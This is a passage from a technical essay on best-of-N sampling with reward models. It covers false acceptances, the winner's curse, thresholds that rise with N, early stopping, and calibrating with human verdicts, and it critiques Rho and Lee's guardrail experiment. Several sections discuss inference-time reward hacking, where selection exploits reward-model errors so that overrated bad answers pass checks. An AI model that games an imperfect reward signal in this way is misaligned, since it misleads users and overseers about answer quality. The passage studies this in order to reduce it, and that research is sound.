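Best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scoring answer, even when none is good enough. If all sixteen answers about the broken headphones fall below the threshold, the customer still gets the least bad one. This would happen even if zero marked the threshold and the reward model scored every answer perfectly. Adding a cut-off at zero would prevent it.

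A cut-off does not prevent failures caused by errors in the scores. If the reward model gives one of the sixteen bad answers a score of +0.5, that answer ranks first and passes the cut-off. Rho and Lee call this a false acceptance and argue that drawing more answers makes it more likely on hard prompts.

### The probability of a false acceptance

Let $R$ be the true anchored reward, $\hat R$ the reward model's estimate of it, and $y^*$ the highest-scoring of $N$ answers. The probability of a false acceptance is

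$$P_{FA}(N)=\Pr\big(\hat R(x,y^*)>0 \ \text{ and } \ R(x,y^*)<0\big).$$

Let $p_g$ be the probability that a single answer from the generator is good, meaning truly acceptable. If the answers are independent, the chance that exactly $k$ of them are good is the binomial probability $q_N(k)=\binom{N}{k}(1-p_g)^{N-k}\,p_g^{k}$. Write $a_{k,N}$ for the probability of a false acceptance when exactly $k$ of the $N$ answers are good. Averaging over $k$ gives

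$$P_{FA}(N)=\sum_{k=0}^{N}a_{k,N}\,q_N(k).$$

Adding another bad answer to the set cannot remove a false acceptance. If a bad answer already has the highest score, and that score is positive, it either keeps the highest score or loses to the new bad answer, whose score is even higher. A bad answer is accepted in both cases, so $a_{k,N+1}\ge a_{k,N}$.

But the next answer may also be good. Grouping the terms of Rho and Lee's sum by the quality of the new answer gives

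$$P_{FA}(N+1)-P_{FA}(N)=(1-p_g)\sum_k q_N(k)\big[a_{k,N+1}-a_{k,N}\big]-p_g\sum_k q_N(k)\big[a_{k,N}-a_{k+1,N+1}\big].$$

Neither sum can be negative, because a new bad answer can only cause a false acceptance and a new good answer can only remove one. So the probability rises when the first term is larger than the second. Rho and Lee treat the negative contributions as negligible because $p_g$ is close to zero on a hard prompt. However, the first term also shrinks as $N$ grows, since a new bad answer changes nothing if a good answer or a falsely accepted one is already winning. A small $p_g$ therefore does not guarantee a rise at every $N$. Rho and Lee initially limit their claim to values of $N$ that are not too large, but leave this condition out of their conclusion.

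### Prompts with no good answers, and prompts with a few

Two illustrative calculations show how much the condition matters. Suppose first that the generator never writes a good answer to a prompt, and that each bad answer has a 5 percent chance of scoring above zero. A false acceptance then occurs whenever at least one score is above zero:

$$P_{FA}(N)=1-0.95^N.$$

This is 5 percent at $N=1$, 34 percent at $N=8$ and 81 percent at $N=32$.

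Now suppose that 5 percent of the answers are good, and that good answers always score above zero and above every bad answer. A false acceptance then requires a set with no good answers in which at least one bad answer scores above zero:

$$P_{FA}(N)=0.95^N\,(1-0.95^N).$$

| N | A good answer wins | A bad answer wins with a score above zero | A bad answer wins with a score below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
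| 1 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 8 | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| 13 | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| 32 | 81% | 16% | 4% |
| 64 | 96% | 4% | 0.1% |

The false acceptance rate peaks near 25 percent at $N=13$ or 14, then falls as sets without a good answer become rare. If only 1 percent of the answers were good, it would peak at 59 percent, at about $N=35$. A developer who never draws more than 32 answers would then see the rate rise but not fall.

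Without a cut-off, best-of-N sampling returns a bad answer in every case counted in the last two columns. Their total falls from 95 percent at $N=1$ to 4 percent at $N=64$, so drawing more answers makes sampling without a cut-off safer here. With a cut-off at zero, false acceptances rise at first because the system accepts more answers of every kind. The share of accepted answers that are bad falls throughout, from 49 percent at $N=1$ to 34 percent at $N=13$ and 16 percent at $N=32$. On a prompt with no good answers, that share is 100 percent at every $N$.

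Both calculations assume that every bad answer independently has a 5 percent chance of being overrated. The average rate would be the same if the reward model overrated all bad answers on 5 percent of prompts and none on the others. If none of the answers were good, the false acceptance rate would then stay at 5 percent however many answers the generator wrote. Real reward models probably make both kinds of error. This may be one reason false positives only doubled in Rho and Lee's experiment, from 104 at $N=1$ to 210 at $N=32$.

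### Why the winner's score is too high

An answer can get the highest of N scores because it is good or because the reward model overrated it, so the selected answers are overrated on average, even if the model's errors average out to zero over all answers. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the effect, in a study of AI systems that try out changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. Applied to best-of-N sampling with fresh scores, it becomes

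$$\mathbb{E}[\text{winner's score}-\text{winner's true quality}]=(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. If the scores are normally distributed, $\kappa_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for 1 draw, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64.

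Suppose the generator's answers about the headphones are on average 3 units below the threshold, and that both their quality and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. Then $h^2$ is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 1.41, which gives these averages:

| N | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| 16 | −0.5 | −1.8 |
| 64 | +0.3 | −1.3 |

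The answers get better with more samples, but their scores rise twice as fast as their quality. With 64 answers, there is about a 67 percent chance that at least one scores above zero, but only an 8 percent chance that at least one is truly acceptable.

A cut-off has a similar effect even when there is only one answer. If an answer is 1 unit below the threshold and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1, it passes a cut-off at zero 16 percent of the time. When it passes, its score is too high by 1.53 units on average.

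The overestimate does no harm to a shop that must send one of the sixteen answers, because the loss from a wrong choice depends only on which answer wins, not on its estimated value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes this point about experiments that compare versions of a product. But a shop that compares the winning score with zero will accept too many answers, and more so as $N$ grows. Rho and Lee's calibrated thresholds rise with $N$ for this reason.

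### When more samples make the answer worse

In the headphones calculation, the winner's true quality improved with every increase in $N$ because the errors were equally large for good and bad answers. If the errors are worse among the highest-scoring answers, true quality can fall as $N$ increases, even while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this reward hacking, although here it results from selection alone, without any training of the generator to exploit the reward model.

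Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a bound on how far best-of-N can fall short of a better way of choosing answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ is larger when the generator rarely writes the answers that the better method would choose, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's average squared error over the generator's answers. The first part falls with $N$, because a larger set is more likely to contain a good answer. The second part grows because best-of-N can make any particular answer up to $N$ times as likely as it was under the generator. If the reward model's errors are concentrated in a few rare answers, selection can therefore multiply the average squared error by $N$. With sixteen samples, a typical error of 0.1 can have the effect of an error of 0.4.

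Huang and colleagues also constructed problems in which the loss does grow this way, so a better proof could not remove the second part. But those are worst cases, and the bound does not imply that a particular reward model will behave so badly.

Using several generators and a public reward model, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as $N$ increased, while the reward model's scores stayed high. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall for ordinary best-of-N on GSM8K. Both works propose more pessimistic selection methods, which place less trust in high scores that may be wrong, and both report that accuracy then holds up as $N$ grows. Huang and colleagues' method still returns an answer every time, so it would return a bad one on a prompt with no good answers.

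#### How many samples are too many?

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, looked for the number of samples, $N$, at which true quality peaks. They present a theorem that, as $N$ grows, true quality either rises steadily, falls steadily, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They describe reward hacking as inevitable, but the theorem allows steady improvement, so it does not show that every imperfect reward model leads to a decline.

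The theorem is also too broad, because it is stated for any bounded measure of true quality. As a counterexample, suppose an answer is good if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent, and bad otherwise. The chance that best-of-N returns a good answer rises to 61 percent at $N=3$, falls to about 5 percent near $N=45$, and rises again to 63 percent at $N=1{,}000$. The result holds when true quality changes direction only once as the score rises, which is a plausible pattern for a reward model that fails only at the top of its range.

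Khalaf and colleagues built that pattern into their first experiment. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and set each answer's score equal to its true quality, except among the highest-scoring answers, where true quality fell as the score rose. Even when only the top 5 percent of answers were affected, a tuned method that sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer gained about 10 percent more true quality than best-of-N with about 50 or more samples.

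Their second experiment did not build in the errors. They trained small reward models, with 44 million parameters, on between 10,000 and 80,000 preferences generated by an established reward model, which they also used to measure true quality. In some runs, they made a quarter of the preference labels wrong. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some of the small models, the true quality of the chosen answer rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. This is better evidence that reward hacking can arise without being deliberately introduced, although developers normally use much larger reward models, and true quality was itself judged by a reward model.

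#### A contest between the highest scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains the turning point by separating the scores of correct and incorrect answers. Best-of-N succeeds when the top-scoring correct answer outscores every incorrect one. Two samples do better than one if a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. With very many samples, the result depends on which group has more extreme scores.

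Suppose both groups of scores follow bell curves, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and wrong answers. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score at roughly

$$N^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

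If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, wrong answers catch up at about 7 samples. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.3, it takes about 260. Small differences in the spread of scores therefore greatly affect how many samples are safe. The formula also ignores how rare correct answers are. On a hard prompt, wrong answers have many more chances at a high score, so they may catch up earlier. However, Yano and colleagues found that correcting for this made little difference to their method's accuracy.

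This analysis also shows that false acceptance can approach 100 percent if bad answers have the more extreme scores, even though a large set will contain many good answers. False acceptance fell towards zero in the earlier calculation with 5 percent good answers because good answers always outscored bad ones.

Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on 2,878 problem-generator combinations, with 10,000 answers for each. The problems came from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, a combination that leads accuracy to fall as $N$ grows. In their examples, accuracy sometimes kept improving with $N$, sometimes levelled off and sometimes fell. A reward model's accuracy on pairs is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour with 64 samples, because pairwise accuracy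 mostly reflects typical scores rather than the highest ones.

Researchers differ on which feature of the scores to watch. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) looks at all of a prompt's scores together and recommends more caution when many answers score near the maximum. Yano and colleagues reply that many very high scores are harmless if most belong to correct answers. Their argument is sound, but a developer selecting answers in live use has the scores and doesn't know which answers are correct.

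### Errors that extra attempts cannot remove

Some systems use a checker that only passes or fails each answer, and return the first one that passes. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, and the checker passes correct answers with probability $T$ and wrong ones with probability $F$, the share of passing answers that are correct is

$$\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}.$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives this as a ceiling on accuracy. The ceiling doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so further attempts make it more likely that an answer passes, but not that a passing answer is good. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise concludes that wrongly passing bad answers limits accuracy permanently, while wrongly failing good ones only slows the search. If 5 percent of answers are good and all of them pass, and 5 percent of bad answers also pass, then 49 percent of the passing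 answers are bad. Under the same assumptions, best-of-N with 64 samples had a false acceptance rate of 4 percent, because it could use the higher scores of the good answers, which a pass-or-fail checker discards.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit on programming tasks. They had language models write programs for each task until one passed the standard tests, then checked that program with more thorough tests. Programs that passed the standard tests were more often faulty when they came from weaker models. Several of these models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited attempts.

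They also gave each working program a value of 1 and each faulty one that passed a penalty between 0 and 8. Although they set no penalty for computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for a faulty program was above 1, the best number for some weak models was zero.

The limit is low because easy tasks tend to produce a pass early, leaving the later attempts for harder tasks. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), experts re-examined mathematics answers that had passed an automatic check. They judged 28 percent to be false positives when the problem had needed two attempts to produce a pass, 35 percent when it had needed three or four, and 49 percent when it had needed five to eight. The rate rose because the later passes came from problems the generator rarely got right, not because extra attempts made the answers worse. Two language models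 that judged the same kinds of answers found only 24 and 13 percent false positives in the five-to-eight group, so a developer who relied on them would have underestimated the false positive rate.

Checking each answer several times helps only if the checker's mistakes are random. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example in which 40 percent of the answers are correct and one check passes 90 percent of those. Among the wrong answers, 60 percent are convincing enough to pass a check three times out of four, and the rest pass one time in twenty. After a single check, 56 percent of the passing answers are correct. A majority vote over very many checks lowers that share to 50 percent, because the convincing wrong answers pass every time. A reward model that has wrongly learned that gold melts at 1,084 degrees would have the same problem, because it would repeat the error each time it scored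 that answer.

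## How can a system stop at a good-enough answer, or decline to give one?

A higher cut-off makes it harder for an overrated answer to pass. Rho and Lee raise the cut-off as the number of samples grows, in a procedure they call best of mini-N in-loop. The generator writes answers in small batches, and the system checks the best one after each batch. The system can stop as soon as an answer passes, and it can return no answer if none does.

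### Batches, checks and exits

The developer chooses a total budget of $N$ answers and a batch size $n$, which allows $L=N/n$ batches. For each prompt, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The generator writes $n$ answers and the reward model scores them.
2. The system takes the highest score so far, over all batches, and compares it with the threshold for that number of answers.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the system returns that answer and stops.
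4. If not, the generator writes another batch.
5. If the budget runs out, the system returns either the best answer it found or no answer at all.

The choice in the last step matters most on hard prompts, where returning the best answer means sending the least bad one. An operator that wants to avoid sending bad answers has to let the system abstain.

Stopping early saves work mainly on easy prompts. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical study of generators combined with checkers, gives the formulas for independent attempts. If each attempt passes with probability $q$, the chance that at least one passes within $L$ attempts is $1-(1-q)^L$, and the average number of attempts is that chance divided by $q$. In this example, each attempt is a batch of four answers, and the generator can write up to eight batches, with the same threshold throughout. If 40 percent of the answers about the order number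 pass, the generator writes 4.6 answers on average instead of 32. If only 1 percent of the answers about the headphones pass, it writes 27.9 on average, and 72 percent of the time it has nothing to send.

### An accelerator and a guardrail

With a threshold of zero at every check, the procedure returns the best answer from the first batch that contains one with a positive score. Rho and Lee call this an inference accelerator and recommend it for tasks where a slightly poor answer does little harm, such as summarising unimportant documents.

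Their other setting, the alignment guardrail, uses thresholds that rise with the number of answers drawn. It is meant for customer service, medical information and other uses where a bad answer costs more than a delay. These are the thresholds from their experiment, with the share of judges who would accept an answer with exactly that score if they saw it alone and the score were correct:

| Answers drawn so far | Threshold | Implied acceptance rate |
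|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.260 | 56% |
| 8 | 0.380 | 59% |
| 12 | 0.517 | 63% |
| 16 | 0.599 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.659 | 66% |
| 24 | 0.698 | 67% |
| 28 | 0.727 | 67% |
| 32 | 0.748 | 68% |

A system with batches of four uses all eight thresholds, while a system with two batches of sixteen uses only 0.599 and 0.748. In the second system, an answer that scores 0.65 reaches the customer if it is in the first batch but not if it is in the second. This is partly justified, because sixteen failures suggest that the prompt is hard, and a high score on a hard prompt is more likely to be a mistake.

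### Where the thresholds come from

Rho and Lee calibrate the guardrail on hard prompts, because an answer that passes there is most likely to be a false acceptance. To find such prompts, they had the generator write 150 answers to each of 500 candidates and counted how many scored above zero. Call this count $T$. They then calculated how likely a count that low would be if 5 percent of the generator's answers to the prompt were acceptable:

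$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(150,\,0.05)\le T\big).$$

An answer passes if it scores above zero. A prompt counts as hard if the probability of so few of its 150 answers passing would be below 1 percent at a pass rate of 5 percent. At that rate, 7.5 answers would pass on average. The probability of at most one passing is 0.4 percent and of at most two is 1.8 percent, so a prompt is hard only if no more than one answer passes.

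The next step is to pool the scores from all the hard prompts. Let $F(r)$ be the share of pooled scores at or below $r$. If the generator writes $N$ answers whose scores are independent draws from this pool, the chance that all of them are at or below $r$ is $F(r)^N$. The threshold $\tau_N$ is the value that satisfies

$$F(\tau_N)^N=F(0),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau_N=\max\Big\{F^{-1}\big(F(0)^{1/N}\big),\,0\Big\}.$$

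The best of $N$ answers should then pass $\tau_N$ as rarely as a single answer passes zero. The maximum in the formula keeps the threshold from falling below zero, because a negative threshold would let the system accept answers that its reward model scores as unacceptable.

Suppose 2 percent of the pooled scores are above zero. For 32 answers, the rule sets $F(\tau_{32})=0.98^{1/32}$, or about 0.9994, so only about one score in 1,600 is above the threshold. The test for hard prompts allows at most one passing answer in 150, so at most 0.67 percent of the pooled scores can be above zero, and at most about one in 4,800 can be above $\tau_{32}$. If all 500 candidates had been hard, the pool would have contained 75,000 scores, with at most about 16 above that threshold.

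The published thresholds suggest that there were far fewer. All five thresholds from $N=16$ to $N=32$ match the formula $0.8975-4.78/N$ to three decimal places. Numerical software commonly estimates an extreme percentile by drawing a straight line between the two nearest values in the data, and doing this with the two highest scores in the pool would produce a formula of this kind. Thresholds based on many scores would rarely fit one so closely. This is an inference from rounded figures, but if correct, the thresholds of 0.599 and 0.748 both depended on just two answers' scores. A new set of answers to the same prompts could have moved them considerably.

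### The effect of checking repeatedly

The calibration rule covers a single check on $N$ answers, but the guardrail checks after every batch, and each check is another chance for a bad answer to pass.

The size of this effect follows from the rule itself. Since the thresholds rise, an answer that fails the check after its own batch also fails every later check. Nothing passes in the whole run if, for each batch $l$, all $n$ new answers score at or below $\tau_{nl}$. For one batch, the probability of this is

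$$F(\tau_{nl})^{n}=\big[F(\tau_{nl})^{nl}\big]^{1/l}=F(0)^{1/l}.$$

Multiplying over the batches gives

$$\Pr(\text{nothing passes})=F(0)^{\,1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1L}.$$

With a single batch, this equals $F(0)$, as intended. If 2 percent of single answers pass zero, the chance that the system releases something rises to 3.0 percent with two batches and 5.3 percent with eight. If only 0.67 percent pass, the rate that the test for hard prompts allows, the chance rises to 1.0 percent with two batches and 1.8 percent with eight. These chances are still low, but with eight batches they are about 2.7 times what the calibration was meant to guarantee.

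The simplest correction is to use the final threshold, $\tau_N$, at every check. The chance that no answer passes in the whole run is then $F(\tau_N)^N$, which equals $F(0)$ however many batches there are. But the system stops early less often, because an answer that scores 0.65 among the first sixteen answers no longer ends the search.

In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) developed a statistical test for systems that sample many answers to a question and look for the most common one. A developer can check the results after every sample and stop at any point, and the probability of wrongly certifying an answer as the most common stays below a chosen limit. The guarantee covers only how common the answer is, so it can't replace an acceptability threshold, but it shows that stopping early need not increase the error rate.

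### Calibrating on the model's own scores

A prompt is hard if the generator rarely writes a truly acceptable answer to it, but the calibration test counts answers that the reward model scores as acceptable. The two can differ widely. The test has the following chance of classing a prompt as hard, depending on the share of answers that score above zero:

| Answers scoring above zero | Chance that the test classes the prompt as hard |
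|---|---|
| 0.5% | 83% |
| 1% | 56% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.4% |

In the earlier example, every answer to the prompt was bad but 5 percent got a positive score, so drawing 32 samples led to a false acceptance 81 percent of the time. Guardrails are meant for exactly this kind of prompt, yet the test would include it in the calibration pool only about once in 250 tries. The pool therefore underrepresents the prompts on which the reward model most often gives bad answers positive scores, and thresholds based on the pool will tend to be too low for those prompts.

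The opposite error can occur when the reward model gives low scores to nearly all answers to a request for a birthday poem, including the good ones. The prompt then counts as hard, and any good poem that does get a high score raises the threshold for the other answers.

Rho and Lee also use the same 150 answers to class a prompt as hard and to calculate the thresholds, which makes the pool look harder than it is. Suppose 1 percent of all possible answers to a prompt would score above zero. The prompt enters the pool only if its sample contains at most one such answer. Samples that meet this condition contain 0.6 such answers on average, or 0.4 percent of the 150. Calculating the thresholds from a second set of answers to the selected prompts would remove this bias.

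*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) encountered a related problem with language models that can abandon a line of reasoning partway through. In theory, the system should give up when the expected reward of continuing falls below a fixed level. But its designers can only estimate that reward, so they set a cut-off on the estimate that produces a chosen rate of abstention. The cut-off corresponds to a level of true reward only if the estimates are well calibrated. Similarly, the pooled scores determine how often an answer passes the guardrail, but measuring how often a passing answer is good requires verdicts from outside the reward model.

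### Averages over different prompts

Pooling the scores also hides differences between hard prompts. Suppose again that 2 percent of the pooled scores are above zero, but that all the high scores come from one tenth of the prompts. The best of 32 answers then passes $\tau_{32}$ about 18 percent of the time on those prompts and never on the rest. The calibration appears to work because the average is still close to 2 percent, but nearly one in five customers who ask a question from that tenth receives an answer that is probably bad.

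*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses systems that generate answers until one passes a series of checks. It treats the probability of a false acceptance as varying from case to case rather than fixed for the checker. The worst cases are errors that the generator tends to make and the checker tends to miss. For example, if the reward model has learned the wrong melting point for gold and scores an answer containing it at 3, that answer will pass a threshold of 0.748.

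Averages are also misleading when a developer decides how many answers to draw. *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes that the quality of the chosen answer may peak after a few draws on one group of prompts and after many on another. The average over both groups can then rise and fall several times, even though each prompt's curve has only one peak. In such cases, it recommends analyzing each prompt or group separately. The shop could likewise calibrate separate thresholds for questions about refunds and questions about orders. But each group would need its own large pool of answers, because only a few high scores determine each threshold.

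### The film-review experiment

Rho and Lee tested the procedure on IMDB film reviews, with computer-generated verdicts in place of human ones. They used Gemma 3 270M, a language model with only 270 million parameters, so they could train everything on a single graphics processor. To make the generator, they trained the model on 10,000 positive reviews so that it would continue the opening words of a review in a positive tone. They then gave it the openings of 12,000 negative reviews and had it write two continuations of each.

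A separate sentiment classifier determined each continuation's true reward, $2(p-0.5)$, where $p$ is the classifier's probability that the text was positive. This reward lies between −1 and 1. To simulate a judge, the researchers added independent Gumbel noise to the two continuations' rewards and to the outside option's reward of zero, then recorded the option with the highest total. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices and kept another 2,000 for testing.

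The noise is large compared with the range of the rewards. A judge who saw a single continuation would accept the best possible one, with a reward of 1, 73 percent of the time and the worst possible one 27 percent of the time. A judge who saw two of the worst possible continuations would pick one of them 42 percent of the time instead of rejecting both. Human judges asked for a positive review would probably reject an openly hostile one more consistently, so in this respect the reward model probably had a harder task than it would have had with human labels.

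Its task was easier in other respects. The simulated judges follow the multinomial logit exactly, so the problems with near-copies cannot arise. More importantly, the outside option has a value of zero on every prompt, so a continuation is acceptable if the classifier rates it more likely positive than not, whatever the film or opening. The experiment tests whether a reward model can learn a single fixed threshold from noisy choices, but not whether it can learn one that varies with the context.

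### What the guardrail held back

On unseen reviews, the average true reward of the answer chosen by best-of-N rose with the number of samples, but so did the number of unacceptable answers with a positive score. These false positives rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32. Rho and Lee present this as evidence about hard prompts, although the test covered prompts of all kinds. With 32 samples, the highest-scoring answer was truly acceptable in 81 percent of cases.

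The next table compares ordinary best-of-32 with the two settings of the new procedure, which each use two batches of sixteen. An answer counts as released if its score passes the threshold and as withheld otherwise.

| | Best-of-32, threshold zero | Guardrail | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable and released | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
| Unacceptable and released | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Acceptable but withheld | 73 | 548 | 73 |
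| Unacceptable and withheld | 178 | 336 | 192 |
| Unacceptable share of released answers | 12.0% | 5.6% | 13.0% |

The first column already includes a cut-off at zero. Without a cut-off, best-of-32 would have released all 2,000 answers, of which 388, or 19.4 percent, were unacceptable. Releasing an answer only if the winning score was positive reduced that share to 12.0 percent, but also withheld 73 acceptable answers.

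The guardrail reduced the number of false positives from 210 to 63, the 70 percent reduction that Rho and Lee report. But it also withheld 884 answers, or 44 percent, compared with 251 for best-of-32 with a threshold of zero. If the shop had instead discarded the released best-of-32 answers at random until 1,116 were left, about 134 false positives would have remained. So roughly half of the reduction came from sending fewer answers, and the other half from better selection. The risk that a released answer was unacceptable fell by about half, from 12.0 to 5.6 percent.

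The guardrail withheld 884 answers, of which 548 were acceptable. It released 147 fewer bad answers than best-of-32 with a threshold of zero, but also 486 fewer good ones, or 3.3 good answers lost for each bad one avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to release a bad answer compared with withholding a good one. A likely reason for losing so many good answers is that the thresholds come from hard prompts but apply to every prompt, including those where most answers are fine.

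Rho and Lee call the loss of quality negligible because the average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. That average probably includes the withheld answers, since removing so many bad ones should have raised it. If so, the guardrail's search finds answers almost as good as those of best-of-32, but the average doesn't reflect the effect on customers who receive no answer.

The size of the test is also unclear. The text gives 1,000 prompts, but the counts for each method add up to 2,000. If the researchers ran each prompt twice, the cases are not independent, and the results are less certain than they would be with 2,000 separate prompts. The difference between 210 and 63 would still be too large to be chance, but the repetition matters for the smaller differences.

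### Threshold or batches?

The guardrail differs from best-of-32 in both its thresholds and its batches, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The comparison is missing a baseline that uses best-of-32 with a single check at 0.748.

If both methods draw the same 32 answers and the highest score is above 0.748, the single check releases an answer, and so does the guardrail, at its first or second check. The guardrail also releases an answer if the best of the first sixteen scores between 0.599 and 0.748. Since it releases at least as many answers as the single check would, its greater caution must come from the higher thresholds. Batching saves time and makes the guardrail slightly more lenient. Applying the higher threshold to the best-of-32 scores would have required no new training and would have shown how much exiting early reduces reliability.

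With the threshold unchanged, the accelerator's use of batches reduced the average time per prompt from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, or 23 percent. Two batches of sixteen were faster than the other batch sizes tested. Smaller batches let the system stop after fewer answers, but they have to run one after another, and a graphics processor generates many answers in parallel, so sixteen can take more than half as long as 32. For the order-number prompt, generating 4.6 answers instead of 32 would reduce the number of answers by 86 percent but the waiting time by much less.

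The accelerator had 225 false positives, 15 more than best-of-32, but the difference may be due to chance. With the same answers and a threshold of zero, both methods would release an answer on the same prompts, because some batch contains a positive score whenever the full set does. They released 1,735 and 1,749 answers, so they must have drawn different samples. That gap of 14 gives an idea of how much the counts vary from run to run.

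### Calibration with human verdicts

No replication of the film-review experiment, with or without human labels, seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest work, *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026), sets its threshold differently. A generator proposes an answer, a verifier scores it and gives feedback, and the generator revises it until a version passes or the permitted rounds run out. A human expert handles any task without a passing answer. The method uses experts' verdicts to choose both the verifier's threshold and the number of rounds.

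Before deployment, the system works through trial tasks, each with a threshold picked at random from a short list. It stops at the first answer that passes, and an expert judges whether that answer meets the organisation's standard. For each combination of threshold and round limit, Cho and Sun then calculate the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were the highest the organisation tolerates. They approve the combination if that probability is low enough, after correcting for testing many combinations at once. The organisation uses the approved combination that releases the most answers. If none qualifies, every task goes to an expert.

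This avoids several weaknesses of the guardrail's calibration. The experts judge the answers that the system would release after all its checks, so errors from repeated checks or overrated winners count toward the measured error rate. The method also doesn't require successive answers to the same task to be independent, or the verifier's scores to be accurate. It limits the share of bad answers among those released, which is more useful to a shop than a limit on how often anything passes on a hard prompt. But that limit is an average over all tasks, so one type of question can still have a much higher error rate than the others.

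Cho and Sun prove that lowering the threshold or adding rounds never reduces the share of tasks on which the system releases an answer. The error rate among those answers can rise or fall, so a developer cannot assume that the strictest threshold is the safest and has to measure the error rate for each setting.

In the case study on MultiHiertt, a set of questions about financial reports, the organisation tolerated an error rate of up to 5 percent. As the number of evaluations grew, the share of new tasks that the system handled without an expert rose from 2.50 to 24.17 percent on average, with an error rate of around 1.20 percent. Experts still handled the remaining tasks, roughly three quarters of the total. Simpler rules, which released an answer after consistently high verifier scores, either exceeded the 5 percent limit or handled at most 1.30 percent of the tasks.

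The shop can need relatively few verdicts if the released answers are very good. Suppose it considers only one threshold, tolerates an error rate of 5 percent, and wants to be 95 percent sure of staying within it. Under the method's rules, 80 judged answers with no errors are enough to approve the longest permitted number of rounds. The shop needs many more verdicts if the true error rate is close to the limit. The number grows with the inverse square of the distance between the two, so halving that distance takes about four times as many verdicts.

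Cho and Sun also prove that more scores cannot replace these verdicts. Two systems can produce identical answers and identical scores while experts accept nearly all of one system's answers and reject many of the other's. The guardrail's calibration used up to 75,000 scores and no new verdicts, so it could not have distinguished two such systems. A shop could keep the reward model and the batches, have its employees judge a few hundred of the answers that pass, and use their verdicts to set the threshold.

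## What other rules decide when to stop or abstain?

With enough verdicts, the shop can measure how often a passing answer is good. It still has to decide what rate is high enough and how many answers are worth generating to find a good one. Other stopping rules settle these questions by penalizing each extra answer, penalizing each bad answer, or limiting the share of bad answers.

### When another answer isn't worth its price

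Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each answer as a closed box that costs something to open and holds a reward of unknown size. This is the Pandora's box problem, which Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. The person opening the boxes keeps the best reward and pays for every box opened. If all the rewards come from the same known distribution, as with repeated answers from one generator, the best rule is to stop at the first reward that reaches a level $\tau$, defined by

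$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v-\tau,\,0)\big]=c,$$

where $v$ is the reward of the next answer and $c$ is its price. Someone who already has an answer at this level would gain exactly $c$ on average by generating another, so there is no profit in going on. The level also equals the average payoff of the whole search after costs, which makes it the acceptance price that Simon worked out for his house seller.

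Suppose the quality of a generator's answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With a penalty of 0.1 units of quality per answer, the stopping level is 0.9 units above the generator's average, and the search takes between five and six answers on average. With a penalty of 0.01, the stopping level is 1.94 units above the generator's average, and the search takes about 38 answers.

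This rule doesn't involve acceptability. On the headphones prompt, where the average answer lies 3 units below the threshold, a search penalty of 0.01 puts the stopping level at −1.06. The search would end with the answer about the 30-day limit, at −1, because the expected improvement from continuing would be too small to justify the penalty.

That decision is right only if the shop has to send an answer. If it can pass the request to an employee, that option is like an already open box containing zero. The next answer would improve on zero by only 0.0004 units on average, far less than its price, so the shop should pass the request on without generating anything. To make this comparison, the shop needs an anchored reward and an estimate of how well the generator does on the prompt.

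### The top one percent

Kalayci and colleagues worked with ordinary reward models. They rejected a fixed threshold because the median score varied widely over 100 prompts, even with the same reward model. Instead, they compare each answer with the 99th percentile of the scores that the same generator gets on the same prompt. If this benchmark is $\kappa$, an answer with score $v$ has an estimated acceptance rate of

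$$\min\left\{\frac{2e^{v}}{e^{v}+e^{\kappa}},\;1\right\}.$$

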